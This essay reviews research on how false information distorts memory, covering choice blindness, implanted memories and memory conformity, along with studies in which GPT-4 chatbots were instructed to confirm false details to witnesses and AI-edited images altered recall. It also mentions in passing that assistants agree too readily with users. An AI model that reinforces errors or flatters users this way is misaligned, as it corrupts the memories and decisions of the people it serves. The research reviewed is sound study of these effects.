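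Cochran's master's thesis, *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (2015), describes the first experiment in detail. Students watched an online slideshow of a thief taking a woman's wallet. About 15 minutes later, they answered ten questions, such as how tall the thief was, on a 15-point scale. After a similar break, they saw their answers again, but the software had moved three of them by four points. A student who had put the thief's height at five feet ten might now see six feet. To make the students think about each answer, Cochran added a follow-up question that was hard or impossible to answer, such as what brand the thief's jacket was. After a final break, the students answered the original ten questions again.

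The analysis covered 165 students. When they changed an answer that Cochran had altered, they moved it towards the false version 81.5% of the time, whereas changes to unaltered answers went equally often in both directions. Counting the altered answers that students left unchanged, about half of all altered answers moved towards the false version, compared with about a fifth that would have moved that way anyway. The shift was modest, averaging about one point of the four.

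Few students seem to have realised what the study was testing. At the end, 4% mentioned something odd that related to its purpose. The figure rises to 36% if it includes everyone who found anything odd or picked the true purpose from a list of four, but a quarter of people guessing at random would pick it. Neither figure measures whether a student noticed a particular altered answer.

Cochran told half of the students that the answers belonged to another participant. On one measure, these students' memories changed more than those of students who believed the answers were their own, and on another measure the two groups did not differ. So the words "you said" don't seem to make a false detail more persuasive. They give the reader an extra way to catch it, by comparing it with what she remembers saying, but many people still miss it.

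The comparison with unaltered answers may exaggerate the effect a little. Seeing those answers again could have reminded students of what they had said. The alterations also went in random directions, so some of the "false" answers were closer to the truth than the originals.

The second experiment, with 379 people, compared those who noticed an alteration with those who didn't. Participants watched slides of a man stealing a stereo from a car and picked him out from six photographs. Later, some were shown a different face from the six as if it were their own choice, and had to explain how they had made it. Over half of them did not notice the switch. Everyone then saw the same six photographs again. The Psychonomic Society's *Mistaking a murderer* notes that they were in a new order.

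Among people who had missed the switch, 54% now picked a different face from their first choice, compared with 13% of those who had noticed it and 35% overall. Those who noticed probably had a better memory of the thief to begin with, so the gap doesn't prove that noticing an alteration protects the memory.

Not everyone who changed their answer chose the false face. Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?* reported the 54% as people who changed their answer to match the false feedback. But Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, point out that only 57% of these changes went to the face the researchers had suggested, which amounts to about 31% of the people who missed the switch. The 57% is still well above chance, because someone changing their answer at random would pick that face one time in five.

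Stille and colleagues ran their own version face to face, with 54 people at Lund University in Sweden. Each person watched a film of a kidnapping, then marked on a 96-millimetre line how far they agreed with each of 20 statements about it, such as "The older man wears glasses". While they were busy with something else, an experimenter used hidden stickers to move three of the marks. Another experimenter then went through the answers with them and asked for their reasons.

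People accepted 39% of the altered answers as their own and corrected the rest. In a second questionnaire a few minutes later, 68% of the altered answers they had accepted had shifted in the false direction, while 19% of unaltered answers had changed at all. The sample was small, and people may have accepted alterations mainly where their memory was already weak. They may also have wanted to be consistent with the reasons they had just given, although all but three people corrected at least one answer.

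Only eight people suspected tampering. The others who objected to an answer assumed that they had made a mistake, and one apologised for being sloppy. When people corrected an answer by marking the line again, 64% of their new marks fell on the same side of the original mark as the false one, and only 17% matched the original exactly. People accepted small alterations more readily than large ones.

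Cochran and colleagues see the same process in the case of Sheryl Hilde, who survived a 2003 shooting at an Oregon campsite that killed her husband. In hospital, medicated and unable to speak, she could not pick Samuel Lawson out of a set of photographs, but police led her through a series of questions that ended with her identifying a man she had seen at the campsite. Weeks later she had no memory of that interview. After reviewing her answers from it, she came to remember Lawson as the killer, and at his trial she said she "always knew it was him". A court convicted him in 2005, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014. This case alone can't show what changed her memory, because she had faced leading questions as well as a record of her replies.

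### When an assistant misquotes its user

These experiments come closer than any other research on human memory to what happens when an assistant misstates what its user said. Suppose the manager tells her assistant in September, "We could aim for March if legal clears it," and in January it replies, "You told me you had decided on March." She did say something similar and has no particular reason to think the wording has changed. Like the people in the experiments, she can catch the error only by comparing the reply with her own memory, and the difference is small. If she senses that something is wrong, she may conclude that she expressed herself badly in September.

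An assistant's wrong reply could come from a faulty memory entry, like the unsupported ones that Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT. Some entries concern things that only the user can check, such as her health. In a study that Cochran and colleagues review, researchers raised people's own ratings of their psychological symptoms, such as trouble concentrating, and over 60% of the people did not notice. A week later, those who had not noticed rated the same symptoms higher than symptoms whose ratings the researchers had not changed.

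Long delays could make the problem worse, and an assistant may bring up a remark months after someone made it. Another study in their review altered people's answers about their own past misconduct, such as shoplifting. People missed about 15% of the alterations when they saw them in the same session, but 36% when they saw them a week later.

The effect may also be weaker with AI assistants. A manager cares more about her launch date than a student does about the height of a thief in a slideshow, so she may be more likely to notice an error. But people failed to notice reversed versions of their own political and moral opinions in more than half of trials. A user may also trust software less than a form she filled in herself, and she can often open the original chat. None of these studies involved an AI, so they can't show which of these differences matters most. Experiments in which a chatbot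 supplied the false detail are a more direct test.

### Memories of whole events

False accounts can also lead people to report events that never happened. In 1995 Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave people true stories from their childhood, collected from relatives, and an invented one about getting lost in a shopping mall. After a few interviews, about a quarter remembered all or part of the invented story. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 2023, 35% did.

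The measured rate of false memories depends on what counts as a memory. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, discuss a study by Shaw and Porter in which 70% of participants appeared to remember committing a crime as a teenager, though they had not. Other researchers reclassified the same accounts and found false memories in 26%. Another 43% believed that the crime had happened but did not seem to remember it. A combined analysis of eight studies found a rate of about 30%.

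Andrews and Brewin raised a different objection in 2024. They re-examined the accounts from the repeated mall experiment and argued that many could contain real memories, so they were not really false. Defenders of the research replied that people build false memories partly from real fragments, so not every detail should be expected to be invented. Loftus, who ran the original study, is a party to this dispute. One experiment avoids part of the problem by using an event that could not have happened. After reading a fake advertisement, 16% of people remembered meeting Bugs Bunny at Disneyland, although he is a Warner Bros. character.

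A newer method, much like memory blindness, gives people a false record of what they said before. It doesn't require a relative's help or a doctored photograph. Otgaar and colleagues asked people which of a list of events they had experienced. Those who said they had never lost their swimming trunks later received a list of events they had supposedly confirmed, which included losing the trunks. Between 9% and 30% then remembered losing them.

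### Resistance, warnings and accurate reminders

Many people resist false information. In the mall experiments, most people did not develop the false memory, and nearly half of those shown the wrong face as their own choice noticed. Stille and colleagues also describe experiments by Sagana and others in which at most 6% of witnesses accepted a switched photograph, and the false information hardly affected their later choices. In an earlier street study, however, 41% missed such a switch.

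It is hard to predict who will resist misinformation. Loftus and colleagues report in their 2025 review that people who do better on intelligence tests are less susceptible on average, but people with exceptionally detailed memories of their own lives accept misinformation about as often as anyone else. People may accept even an obvious falsehood. In 1979 Loftus found that people rejected information that blatantly contradicted what they had seen. O'Donnell and Chan (2025) repeated that experiment in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?* and did not find the same resistance, as Loftus (2025) acknowledges in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*.

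An analysis by Blank and Launay found that telling people afterwards that they might have received false information cut the effect by nearly half on average, though it removed the effect completely in some experiments and did nothing in others. Warnings about a specific item work much better than general ones, so marking a doubtful sentence probably helps more than putting a notice under every reply that the assistant can make mistakes. People were also more likely to accept a false detail if they had met it three times rather than once, and an assistant may use the same memory entry in dozens of conversations.

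Accurate information, by contrast, improves recall. In the 1978 experiment with 90 students, some read a question that did not mention a sign.

| What the question mentioned | Students who later chose the right sign |
|---|---|
| The right sign | 21 of 30 |
| No sign | 19 of 30 |
| The wrong sign | 13 of 30 |

The benefit in this small group could be due to chance, but the experiment with 648 students confirmed it. After two days, students in that experiment whose question mentioned no sign were only guessing, while those whose question mentioned the right sign did better. Good notes could therefore leave people with a better memory of a meeting than no notes. The students also became more confident after reading about either sign, right or wrong, so feeling surer of the launch date after reading the notes is no extra reason to think the date is right.

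## Experiments in which an AI supplied the false detail

In classic experiments on the misinformation effect, researchers wrote the false detail into a question or a story. In several newer ones, a chatbot or picture-editing software supplied it. Related studies look at what people remember after writing something with a chatbot's help.

### A chatbot that questioned witnesses

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested a chatbot as a police interviewer. Elizabeth Loftus was one of the researchers. They showed 200 people a silent security video, two and a half minutes long, of an armed robbery at a shop. After a short game of Pac-Man, they divided the viewers at random into four groups of 50:

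- The control group answered no questions at this stage.
- The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail.
- The scripted-chatbot group answered the same 25 questions one at a time in a chat window. The researchers told them that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.
- The generative-chatbot group heard the same story about a police chatbot and got the same questions, but this chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and commented on their answers.

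One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car". The robbers had arrived on foot. As with the stop sign in the 1978 experiment, the false detail was mentioned in passing in a question about something else.

The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to tell people that their answer fitted the evidence if it was correct or agreed with the false detail, and usually to add more information. When someone answered yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot called the answer correct and added that the camera had probably captured the robbers' vehicle. Another participant rightly doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

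After another short break, everyone answered 25 questions about the video on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Five of the questions were about the false details, and any answer on the "yes" side counted as a false memory. Nearly everyone took the same test again a week later.

| Group | False memories in the first session | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
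| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of items, not of people. In the first session, the generative-chatbot group reported an average of 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4%. The paper sometimes describes this as 36.4% of users being misled, but the average doesn't show how many people were misled. It would be roughly the same if everyone had accepted about two false details or if about a third had accepted all five and the rest none.

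The best-known result is that the generative chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition. A week later the ratio was 1.8, because the control group's false memories had nearly doubled while the chatbot group's had hardly changed. The difference shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16.

The first test may explain part of the control group's increase. It asked, for example, whether people had seen a robber with a tattoo, so a week later some of them might have found the idea familiar without knowing why. Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from a chatbot are more stable than others. It is also possible that the people most likely to accept the false details had already done so in the first session.

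The researchers also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high in the generative-chatbot group as in the control group. But their score mixes confidence with the number of false memories. Each false memory scored between 1 and 3, depending on how firmly the person had answered yes, yet the control group averaged 0.475, which is possible only if the absence of a false memory counted as zero. The score would therefore rise if more people had false memories, even if their confidence in those memories were no higher.

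Some participants may also have trusted the police chatbot without remembering the detail. Someone who hears that official records mention a tattoo has a fairly good reason to answer "probably yes". The questionnaire couldn't distinguish this answer from one based on a memory of seeing the tattoo.

It is unclear who was most at risk. People with less experience of chatbots reported more false memories, but so did people with more experience of AI in general. Age, gender and education, the traits the researchers had named in advance, made no detectable difference.

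### Feedback and conversation

The scripted and generative chatbots asked the same questions, so the gap of about 10 points between them in the first session mainly reflects the comments. The scripted chatbot did not do significantly worse than the survey. Asking misleading questions in a chat window rather than a survey therefore seems to matter much less than telling people that their wrong answers were right.

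A human interviewer could also distort people's memories through feedback. "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them," Loftus said in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which confirming feedback strengthened false memories in witness interviews, and an experiment in which false information from a social robot influenced people about as much as false information from a human. Their own study had no human interviewer. The MIT Media Lab, where most of the team worked, concludes in an overview of this research that AI systems have "an unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". The experiments it covers don't support the word "unprecedented", because none of them compared an AI with a person.

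Much of the same team then tested whether a chatbot could mislead people about something they had read. In Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), *Slip Through the Chat*, 180 people each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. One group did nothing further. The others either read a summary by GPT-4o or discussed the article with it, and the AI was either honest or mixed false points with true ones. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether a point had appeared in the original article, ten about real points and five about false ones.

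The blog post *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* gives an example from the shoplifting article. The misleading chatbot mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance. It then asked what the participant thought about balancing security and privacy, so anyone who answered was already thinking about the false claim.

Hedrih (2026) writes in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and recognised the fewest real points. The blog post, which is anonymous, puts their false memories at 2.92 times the control group's. It doesn't give the control group's rate, so the figure gives little idea of how many false points people accepted.

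The result for misleading summaries is less clear, though it matters more for meeting notes, which people mostly read. The paper's abstract states that misleading summaries increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* adds that people retained less of the real information after either misleading version. According to Hedrih, the drop after reading a summary could also have been due to chance.

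With only 36 people in each group and five false points per person, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Decades of research on written misinformation suggest that false summaries do some harm. The new finding is that a misleading conversation did more harm than a misleading summary, although the experiment doesn't establish why. People may think harder about a claim when they have to reply to it, or the chatbot may have repeated the claim more often.

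The misleading chatbot also made people less sure of their correct memories. A colleague who remembers the condition about legal is less likely to correct the notes if the assistant has made her doubt her memory.

### Edited photographs and videos

AI can also change the photographs that people might use to check an account. Some phones remove unwanted objects from an image or combine the best parts of several shots. If someone photographs the whiteboard after the September meeting and the software removes the question mark after "March", the photograph will match the wrong notes.

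*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 200 Americans spent two minutes looking at 24 images, including everyday scenes, news photographs and documentary pictures. After playing Pac-Man for two minutes, they looked at a second set. For some groups, the researchers had used AI to edit 12 of the images, for instance by adding a military vehicle, changing a woman's expression or removing signs of melting ice. For others, they had turned the images into five-second videos. The participants then answered questions about the original images, with the relevant part of each picture hidden.

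| What people saw the second time | False memories about the 12 images | Confidence in false memories, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The original images | 2.27 | 4.5 |
| Videos made from the original images | 2.84 | 4.4 |
| Edited images | 3.77 | 5.0 |
| Videos made from edited images | 4.64 | 5.4 |

Edited images led to about two thirds more false memories than the originals, and videos of edited images led to about twice as many as the originals. The increase for videos of the original images was not statistically significant. The groups did about equally well on the 12 images that nobody had edited, so the difference probably came from the edits and not from one group having worse memories.

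All three kinds of edit increased false memories. For videos of edited images, the rate was 45% when the edit involved a person, 37% for an object and 33% for the surroundings. The control group's rates for the same images were 19%, 16% and 10%.

The comparison probably overstates the harm, because the control group saw the correct images twice, and accurate reminders can improve memory. A group that saw nothing the second time would have shown how much of the gap came from that improvement.

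Everyone knew that the second set of images had been through some kind of AI filter, and the images had a label saying so. The edits still distorted people's memories, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues take as evidence that such labels may not be enough. But since every group saw the label, the experiment can't show whether it helped a little or not at all. The label also didn't identify which details had changed, as the more effective kind of warning does.

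### Whose idea was it?

The errors described so far are mistakes about what happened. Writing with a chatbot can also cause source confusion, in which people no longer know which ideas and sentences were their own.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, measured how well people remember what they made with a chatbot. They asked 184 people to suggest solutions to eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each person came up with 40 short ideas and then wrote a sentence about each. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination. About a week later, the researchers showed them their sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, people said whether they had used the chatbot for the idea and for the wording.

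| How people had worked | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and sentence both their own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot's idea, own sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own idea, chatbot's sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Idea and sentence both with the chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People remembered where ideas came from best when they had worked alone and worst when they had mixed their own work with the chatbot's. When they had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they correctly identified its source less than half the time and usually claimed the idea as their own.

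The paper describes this result as a 95% drop in the odds of a correct answer. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they fell from about 12 (at 92.4% correct) to about 0.6 (at 37.7% correct). The percentage of correct answers fell by 55 points, or about three fifths. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who mistakes odds for percentages would think that almost nobody got the answer right.

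The test may have made mixed work look especially bad because it showed people the finished sentence but not the original idea. Someone who recognises her own wording might reasonably assume that the idea was hers too, which is wrong for mixed work but right when both came from the same source. This assumption would explain much of the pattern, although people also make it in real life when they reread an old document.

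Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how often people were guessing. Among the items they recognised, people seemed to remember the source of the sentence 62% of the time and the source of the idea only 39% of the time. When they guessed, they tended to claim ideas as their own but credit sentences to the chatbot, perhaps because fluent writing looked like the chatbot's work. More than half of the participants said they used style as a clue.

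People's confidence about the source of an idea was a poor guide to whether they were right. It averaged 85 out of 100 for their own work and about 80 for mixed work, a small drop compared with the fall in accuracy. When an idea came from the chatbot but was written in people's own words, those who were more confident were very slightly more likely to be wrong.

On topics they had worked on, people also said they remembered 39% of the sentences they had never seen. These sentences contained distinctive invented names, such as a kelp called AquaClean, which should have made them easier to reject.

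This study is more about who gets credit for an idea than whether the idea is true, since none of the chatbot's ideas had to be false. It also had no comparison group in which people worked with another person. Earlier research found that people in brainstorming groups unknowingly claim one another's ideas, so the gap may have little to do with AI. But people now write with chatbots every day, and journals or courts may ask them months later which parts the AI wrote. An honest answer from memory could easily be wrong, but a saved chat or edit history would settle most of these questions.

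### Errors that nobody planted

Unlike the first three experiments, *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a chatbot that the researchers had not set up to mislead people. They showed 28 people a confusing 36-second video of a convenience store robbery, waited 15 minutes, and asked them to write a witness statement with help from GPT-4. Thirteen people used the ordinary version. The other 15 used a version instructed to ask open questions, such as "What color was the vehicle?", and avoid leading ones, such as "Was the vehicle red?" The researchers based these instructions on a guide to questioning witnesses. An hour later, everyone answered 50 factual questions about the video.

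The two groups scored almost the same, averaging 24.23 with the ordinary version and 24.20 with the guided one. Leading questions could still be harmful, because an experiment with so few people would probably have missed a difference of two or three points. It also had no group that wrote without GPT and no memory test beforehand, so it can't show whether GPT improved people's recall, damaged it or had no effect.

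The interviews are more useful because they show how false details can arise without anyone planting them. GPT added sounds to one participant's statement about a silent video, and the participant noticed and had it corrected. Mistakes about the number of people or the colour of their clothes were harder to judge, and participants tended to blame their own uncertain memory. One said that because he "wasn't too sure", he didn't know how to correct the added details. Another assumed she was right because GPT hadn't told her she was wrong.

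The ordinary version also asked leading questions by accident. It asked one participant, "Was there an accomplice acting as a lookout for the intruder?" He found such questions helpful because they drew his attention to things he had overlooked. They may well have, but a question about a lookout can also suggest that there was one, just as Chan's question about a camera suggested a car.

The guided version had a similar difficulty. One participant said its questions had helped her turn "a person fell" into "a person wearing black pants fell". The black pants could be a real memory she would otherwise have left out or a guess she made because the chatbot asked for more detail, and only the video could show which. An interviewer who wants accurate statements therefore has to avoid leading questions and also make it easy to answer "I don't know".

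### From the laboratory to daily use

How many false memories an assistant causes depends on how many false statements its user takes in and how often each one changes what the user remembers. The experiments with planted errors address only the second factor, because the researchers chose how many false statements to include. In the robbery study, they put a false detail in one question in five.

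Suppose someone reads 50 false statements in AI meeting notes over a year. If the 16-point difference that remained after a week in the robbery study applied to her, she would form about eight false memories that she wouldn't otherwise have had. But there is little reason to expect the same figure in daily use, which differs from the experiments in many ways.

| In the experiments | In daily use | Likely effect on false memories per error |
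|---|---|---|
| Researchers planted plausible errors | Errors are mostly accidental, and some are absurd | Fewer |
| The robbery chatbot had instructions to reinforce false details | Assistants have no such instructions, though they may agree too readily | Fewer |
| People watched strangers or looked at unfamiliar pictures | People recall their own work and lives | Probably fewer |
| People couldn't check the original | A recording, transcript or old chat may be available | Fewer, if people look |
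| The false detail came minutes after the event | People may read or hear it months later | More |
| People met the false detail in one short session | It may reappear in notes, calendars and replies | More |
| The last memory test came within about a week | People may rely on the memory for years | Unknown |

The planted errors weaken the comparison less than they first appear to. People can easily reject an absurd mistake, such as a sound in a silent video, so the accidental errors that matter are the plausible ones. Khairy and colleagues found that assistants overstated decisions when answering questions about meetings. An error of that kind, such as "The team agreed to launch in March", is at least as believable as the planted detail of a robber's tattoo.

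A more serious difference is that the generative chatbot was instructed to reinforce false details. An ordinary assistant has no orders to tell a doubtful witness that official records contradict her. Many assistants do agree too readily with their users, which may strengthen the manager's mistake if she wrongly believes that the team settled on March. But if she doubts the date, the assistant may agree with her doubt, which would protect her. The chatbot result is therefore best read as evidence of what happens when an AI defends an error, not of what typically happens when people use one.

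People also know far more about their own meetings than about a robbery they watched once. The manager can compare the notes with her plans, her emails and what the lawyer has said since, which should help her catch large errors. It may help less with small changes of wording, since people in the memory-blindness experiments often accepted altered versions of answers they had given minutes earlier.

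Delay, however, increases the risk. In the robbery study, people encountered the false detail while the video was still fresh in their minds, whereas an assistant may bring up a meeting months later, when people's memories of it are weaker and easier to alter. Repetition also adds to the risk, and Loftus and colleagues report that people accept repeated misinformation more readily when it reaches them in different forms. For example, someone might read a wrong launch date in the notes, see it in a calendar and hear it in a spoken reply.

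The experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, all of which OpenAI has since surpassed, so the results may not apply to newer models. Better models make fewer false statements, but each remaining one could be more persuasive if it is well written and comes from an assistant that is nearly always right. None of these studies tested whether a long record of correct answers makes people less careful.

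The experiments make it likely that a false statement from an AI can change what some people report, as false statements from other sources do. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Research on AI-drafted police reports comes closer to real work, but all five studies used tasks the researchers had set up.

The experiments also tested people one at a time, whereas six people attended the September meeting. The attendees' separate memories offer some protection against a mistake in the notes, but less if all six have read those notes.

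## What happens when a group relies on one account

If a manager forgets that a launch date depended on the legal department, a lawyer may still remember and correct her. But people who discuss an event or read the same account of it often make the same mistakes when they recall it.

Memory conformity is the tendency of people to change their report of an event to be more like someone else's after hearing it. Sometimes only the report changes. A colleague who agrees with the others may privately think they are wrong, and would give her own version if someone asked her alone. In other cases she comes to believe the others' version, or even to remember it, and repeats it when asked alone.

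### Details that only the other witness saw

In *Memory conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed pairs of people a video of a crime, filmed from a different angle for each partner, so that each saw details the other could not. Some pairs then discussed the video, and everyone took a memory test alone. Of those who had discussed it, 71% reported at least one of two details that they could only have heard from their partner. Adults over 60 were no more likely to do this than those under 30.

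The 71% is the share of people who reported borrowed details, not the share of details that were borrowed. Those details were real, since the partner had seen them. The mistake was to report them as part of one's own memory, which could lead an investigator to count two witnesses to something only one of them saw.

In 2001, Roediger, Meade and Bergman tested whether people pick up errors from someone they recall with. A participant and an accomplice of the researchers looked at six household scenes, then took turns recalling objects from them. The accomplice sometimes named an object that hadn't been there. When participants later recalled the scenes alone, they listed more of these absent objects than people who hadn't heard them named. The effect was stronger when participants had seen each scene for 15 seconds rather than 60, and when the object was one they would expect, such as a toaster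 in a kitchen.

Wright, Memon and colleagues report in *When Eyewitnesses Talk* that many participants said they remembered seeing objects that had not been there. In another experiment, people went through their own reports and tried to mark the details that had come only from their partner. They recognised about half of these and said they had seen the other half themselves.

*Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses* (Gabbert, Wright and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from a real investigation. After the murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh in 2003, witnesses waited together in a small room. One mentioned that the killer wore a camouflage jacket, several others then told police the same, and the jacket went into a national alert. Surveillance footage showed the killer wearing a grey hooded sweatshirt.

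### Temporary and lasting errors

In a 2011 brain-imaging study, Micah Edelson and colleagues distinguished between people going along with a group's answers and a lasting change in their memories. People watched a film in small groups and answered questions about it alone. Some days later, they answered again in a scanner after seeing answers that supposedly came from the rest of their group. For some questions that people had first answered correctly, all of these answers were wrong, and people went along with them nearly 70% of the time.

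The researchers later told participants that the group's answers had been random, and tested them again. Participants still gave the wrong answer on 40.8% of the questions where they had gone along with the group, and returned to the right answer on the rest. The scans had shown more activity in the hippocampus and amygdala, regions involved in memory and emotion, when people saw the group answers that led to lasting errors. This fits the idea that the group's answers had changed what people stored, although a scan can't show what anyone remembers.

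*Social Conformity in Autism* compared the influence of other people with that of a computer algorithm. It reports that participants without autism made lasting errors on 27.0% of the questions where people had supplied the misleading answer and 19.2% of those where the algorithm had. These percentages include questions on which participants never gave in. Edelson's figure, calculated the same way, would be about 28%. So misleading answers from software can also lead to lasting errors, though in this group they led to fewer than answers from people did.

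The effects of wrong statements may also last longer than those of right ones. Allan and Gabbert, in *I still think it was a banana*, had students answer questions about household scenes after hearing a partner's answer over an intercom, such as "I'm sure it was a banana." The partner's answers were recordings. Confident wrong answers reduced the students' accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing. In a second experiment, wrong answers still lowered accuracy a day later, while right ones had no lasting benefit.

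### Being right and fitting in

People adopt someone else's account partly because they want to be right, as when a witness trusts another witness's memory more than her own, and partly because they want to fit in, as when someone lets a friend's mistake pass because correcting it would be rude. Wright and colleagues call these informational and normative influence.

An experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman shows how higher stakes affect the two motives. People picked a culprit from a line-up after hearing the experimenters' accomplice choose the wrong person. Believing that police and courts would use the results made them go along with the wrong choice less often when the task was easy, but more often when it was hard. A costly dispute in January about the launch date could therefore lead a colleague with a clear memory to speak up, and one who isn't sure to rely more heavily on the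 notes.

The desire to be right can plainly lead people to defer to an AI account. People defer to witnesses who seem confident or had a better view. In one experiment, both members of a pair saw pictures for the same length of time, but the researchers told them that one had looked for twice as long. Those who thought they had looked for less time conformed more. An AI notetaker that captured every word seems like the partner who looked longer, and it writes "The team agreed to launch in March" without an "I think". It does have an advantage in recording which words people spoke, but a much smaller one in judging whether those words amounted to a decision.

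People should feel less pressure to agree with an AI assistant's notes than with another person's account, because they don't have to worry about offending the software. But that pressure can return once the notes circulate. If a manager forwards notes that give a date in March and two coworkers plan around it, a lawyer who remembers a different date can't dispute it without contradicting people she works with. Gabbert and colleagues report that friends and romantic partners conform to each other more than strangers do, so coworkers may also conform more than the strangers in most experiments.

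There is also reason to expect that people will conform less to notes than to other people. When Allan and Gabbert told other students that the voice was a recording of an earlier participant, its answers had no reliable effect. Those students also hadn't sat beside the speaker while looking at the pictures, so the recording may not fully explain the difference. However, Gabbert and colleagues describe a similar result in which people repeated false details more often after hearing them in conversation than after reading them.

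### When people follow an AI's answer

*In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) compared how much people conform to answers from AI and from other people. The 296 volunteers, mostly aged around 20, looked at household scenes for 30 seconds or two minutes and then answered questions such as whether a kettle was black or grey. On many questions, the screen first showed an answer attributed to either an image-reading AI or another person, but the researchers had set all these answers in advance. They measured conformity by how much more accurate people were after seeing a right answer than after seeing a wrong one.

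In the first experiment, people followed a source more if they had heard that it was right eight times in ten rather than six. The AI and the human had about the same influence. Both were in fact right only half the time, yet compared with their own memory, people rated the AI higher than the human.

The second experiment labelled each answer "very likely", "likely" or "as likely as not" to be correct. People followed answers with the two stronger labels more, and they relied on "very likely" answers most when they had seen the scene only briefly, even though answers with each label were still right half the time. In the third experiment the labels matched the real accuracy, and people with a weaker memory of the scene made more use of the more accurate answers. With labels on each answer, the AI's unearned advantage in the ratings largely disappeared.

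People therefore seem able to adjust their trust in an AI if it accurately reports its confidence. Meeting notes usually don't show how confident the tool was in each line, so readers have to judge a line by the tool's general reputation. Allan and colleagues tested people only while the suggested answer was on the screen, so their results can't show whether anyone's memory changed.

No published study appears to have tested AI meeting notes in a real group whose members had all attended the meeting. Chan and colleagues, like the other researchers who used chatbots to supply false details, tested people one at a time. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* suggests that AI could serve as a team's institutional memory and reduce repeated mistakes by recalling past decisions, but this is a proposal, not a finding. In a direct test, some groups would get accurate notes, some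 would get notes containing a false decision, and some would get none. Researchers would then question each member alone, before the group talked and again weeks later.

### When discussion removes errors

Talking about an event can also correct mistakes. Vredeveldt and van Koppen (2018), in *Recounting a Common Experience*, showed 75 pairs of strangers a 70-second film of a car chasing two people. Interviewers first questioned everyone alone, then questioned 25 pairs separately again and 50 pairs together. Half of the pairs interviewed together received advice on how to help each other remember, but the advice had no clear effect.

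| Average per pair over the first two interviews | Separate both times | Joint second interview, no advice | Joint second interview, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct details | 57.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Errors | 14.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

The small differences in correct details could be due to chance. Pairs in joint interviews left out about a fifth of the correct details they had given earlier, but the interviewers already had those from the first round. In an exploratory analysis, the difference in errors across the three groups was statistically significant, but it was no longer significant once the researchers included a third interview, which everyone did alone. Two earlier studies had also found that joint interviews made testimony more accurate.

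These results are consistent with the experiments on conformity because the situations differed. Conformity experiments arrange for one person to hear something from a partner that doesn't match what she saw. In the joint interviews, both people had seen the same film and made their own mistakes, so one could often catch the other's.

Whether anyone objects also matters. Kękuś, Szpitalak and colleagues (2024), in *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories*, had 36 pairs discuss a film by video call. The two partners had seen different versions; a thief's cap, for instance, was red in one and black in the other. People who let a partner's wrong answer pass usually got that question wrong when they later answered alone, while those who had disputed it usually got it right. Objecting may not itself protect memory, since people with a clear memory are more likely to object.

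Once everyone has read the same notes, they may no longer have the disagreements that make this correction possible. Vredeveldt and van Koppen advise police to interview witnesses separately first and together afterwards. Similarly, before they open the notes, colleagues could each write down what they think they decided.

Research on crime witnesses supports writing things down early. Gabbert and colleagues describe a questionnaire that witnesses fill in by themselves soon after an event. In one test, people who had completed it recalled about 30% more correct details a week later than people who had no early chance to recall the event. In another test, people who had completed it were better at resisting misleading information. A late warning helped much less. When researchers told people a week after a discussion that their partner might have misled them, 28% still repeated at least one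 false detail, compared with 32% of those who weren't warned.

### Three witnesses and one summary

Relying on a shared account can be sensible. *Explicit Mentalizing Mechanisms and Their Adaptive Role in Memory Conformity* (Wheeler, Allan and colleagues, 2013) describes a growing view that memory conformity is often useful social behaviour. Whether a group benefits from relying on one account depends on how often that account is right.

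Suppose three colleagues each answer yes or no to whether the team agreed on March. Each is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the group goes with the majority. The group is then right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 89.6% when p = 0.8.

Now suppose all three read the same summary. Each has a 0.4 chance of adopting its version whatever she remembers, and otherwise relies on her own memory. If the summary is right, each person is right with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. If it is wrong, she is right only when she ignores it and remembers correctly, with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

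| What the three have read | Each person is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 80% | 89.6% |
| A correct summary | 88% | 96.0% |
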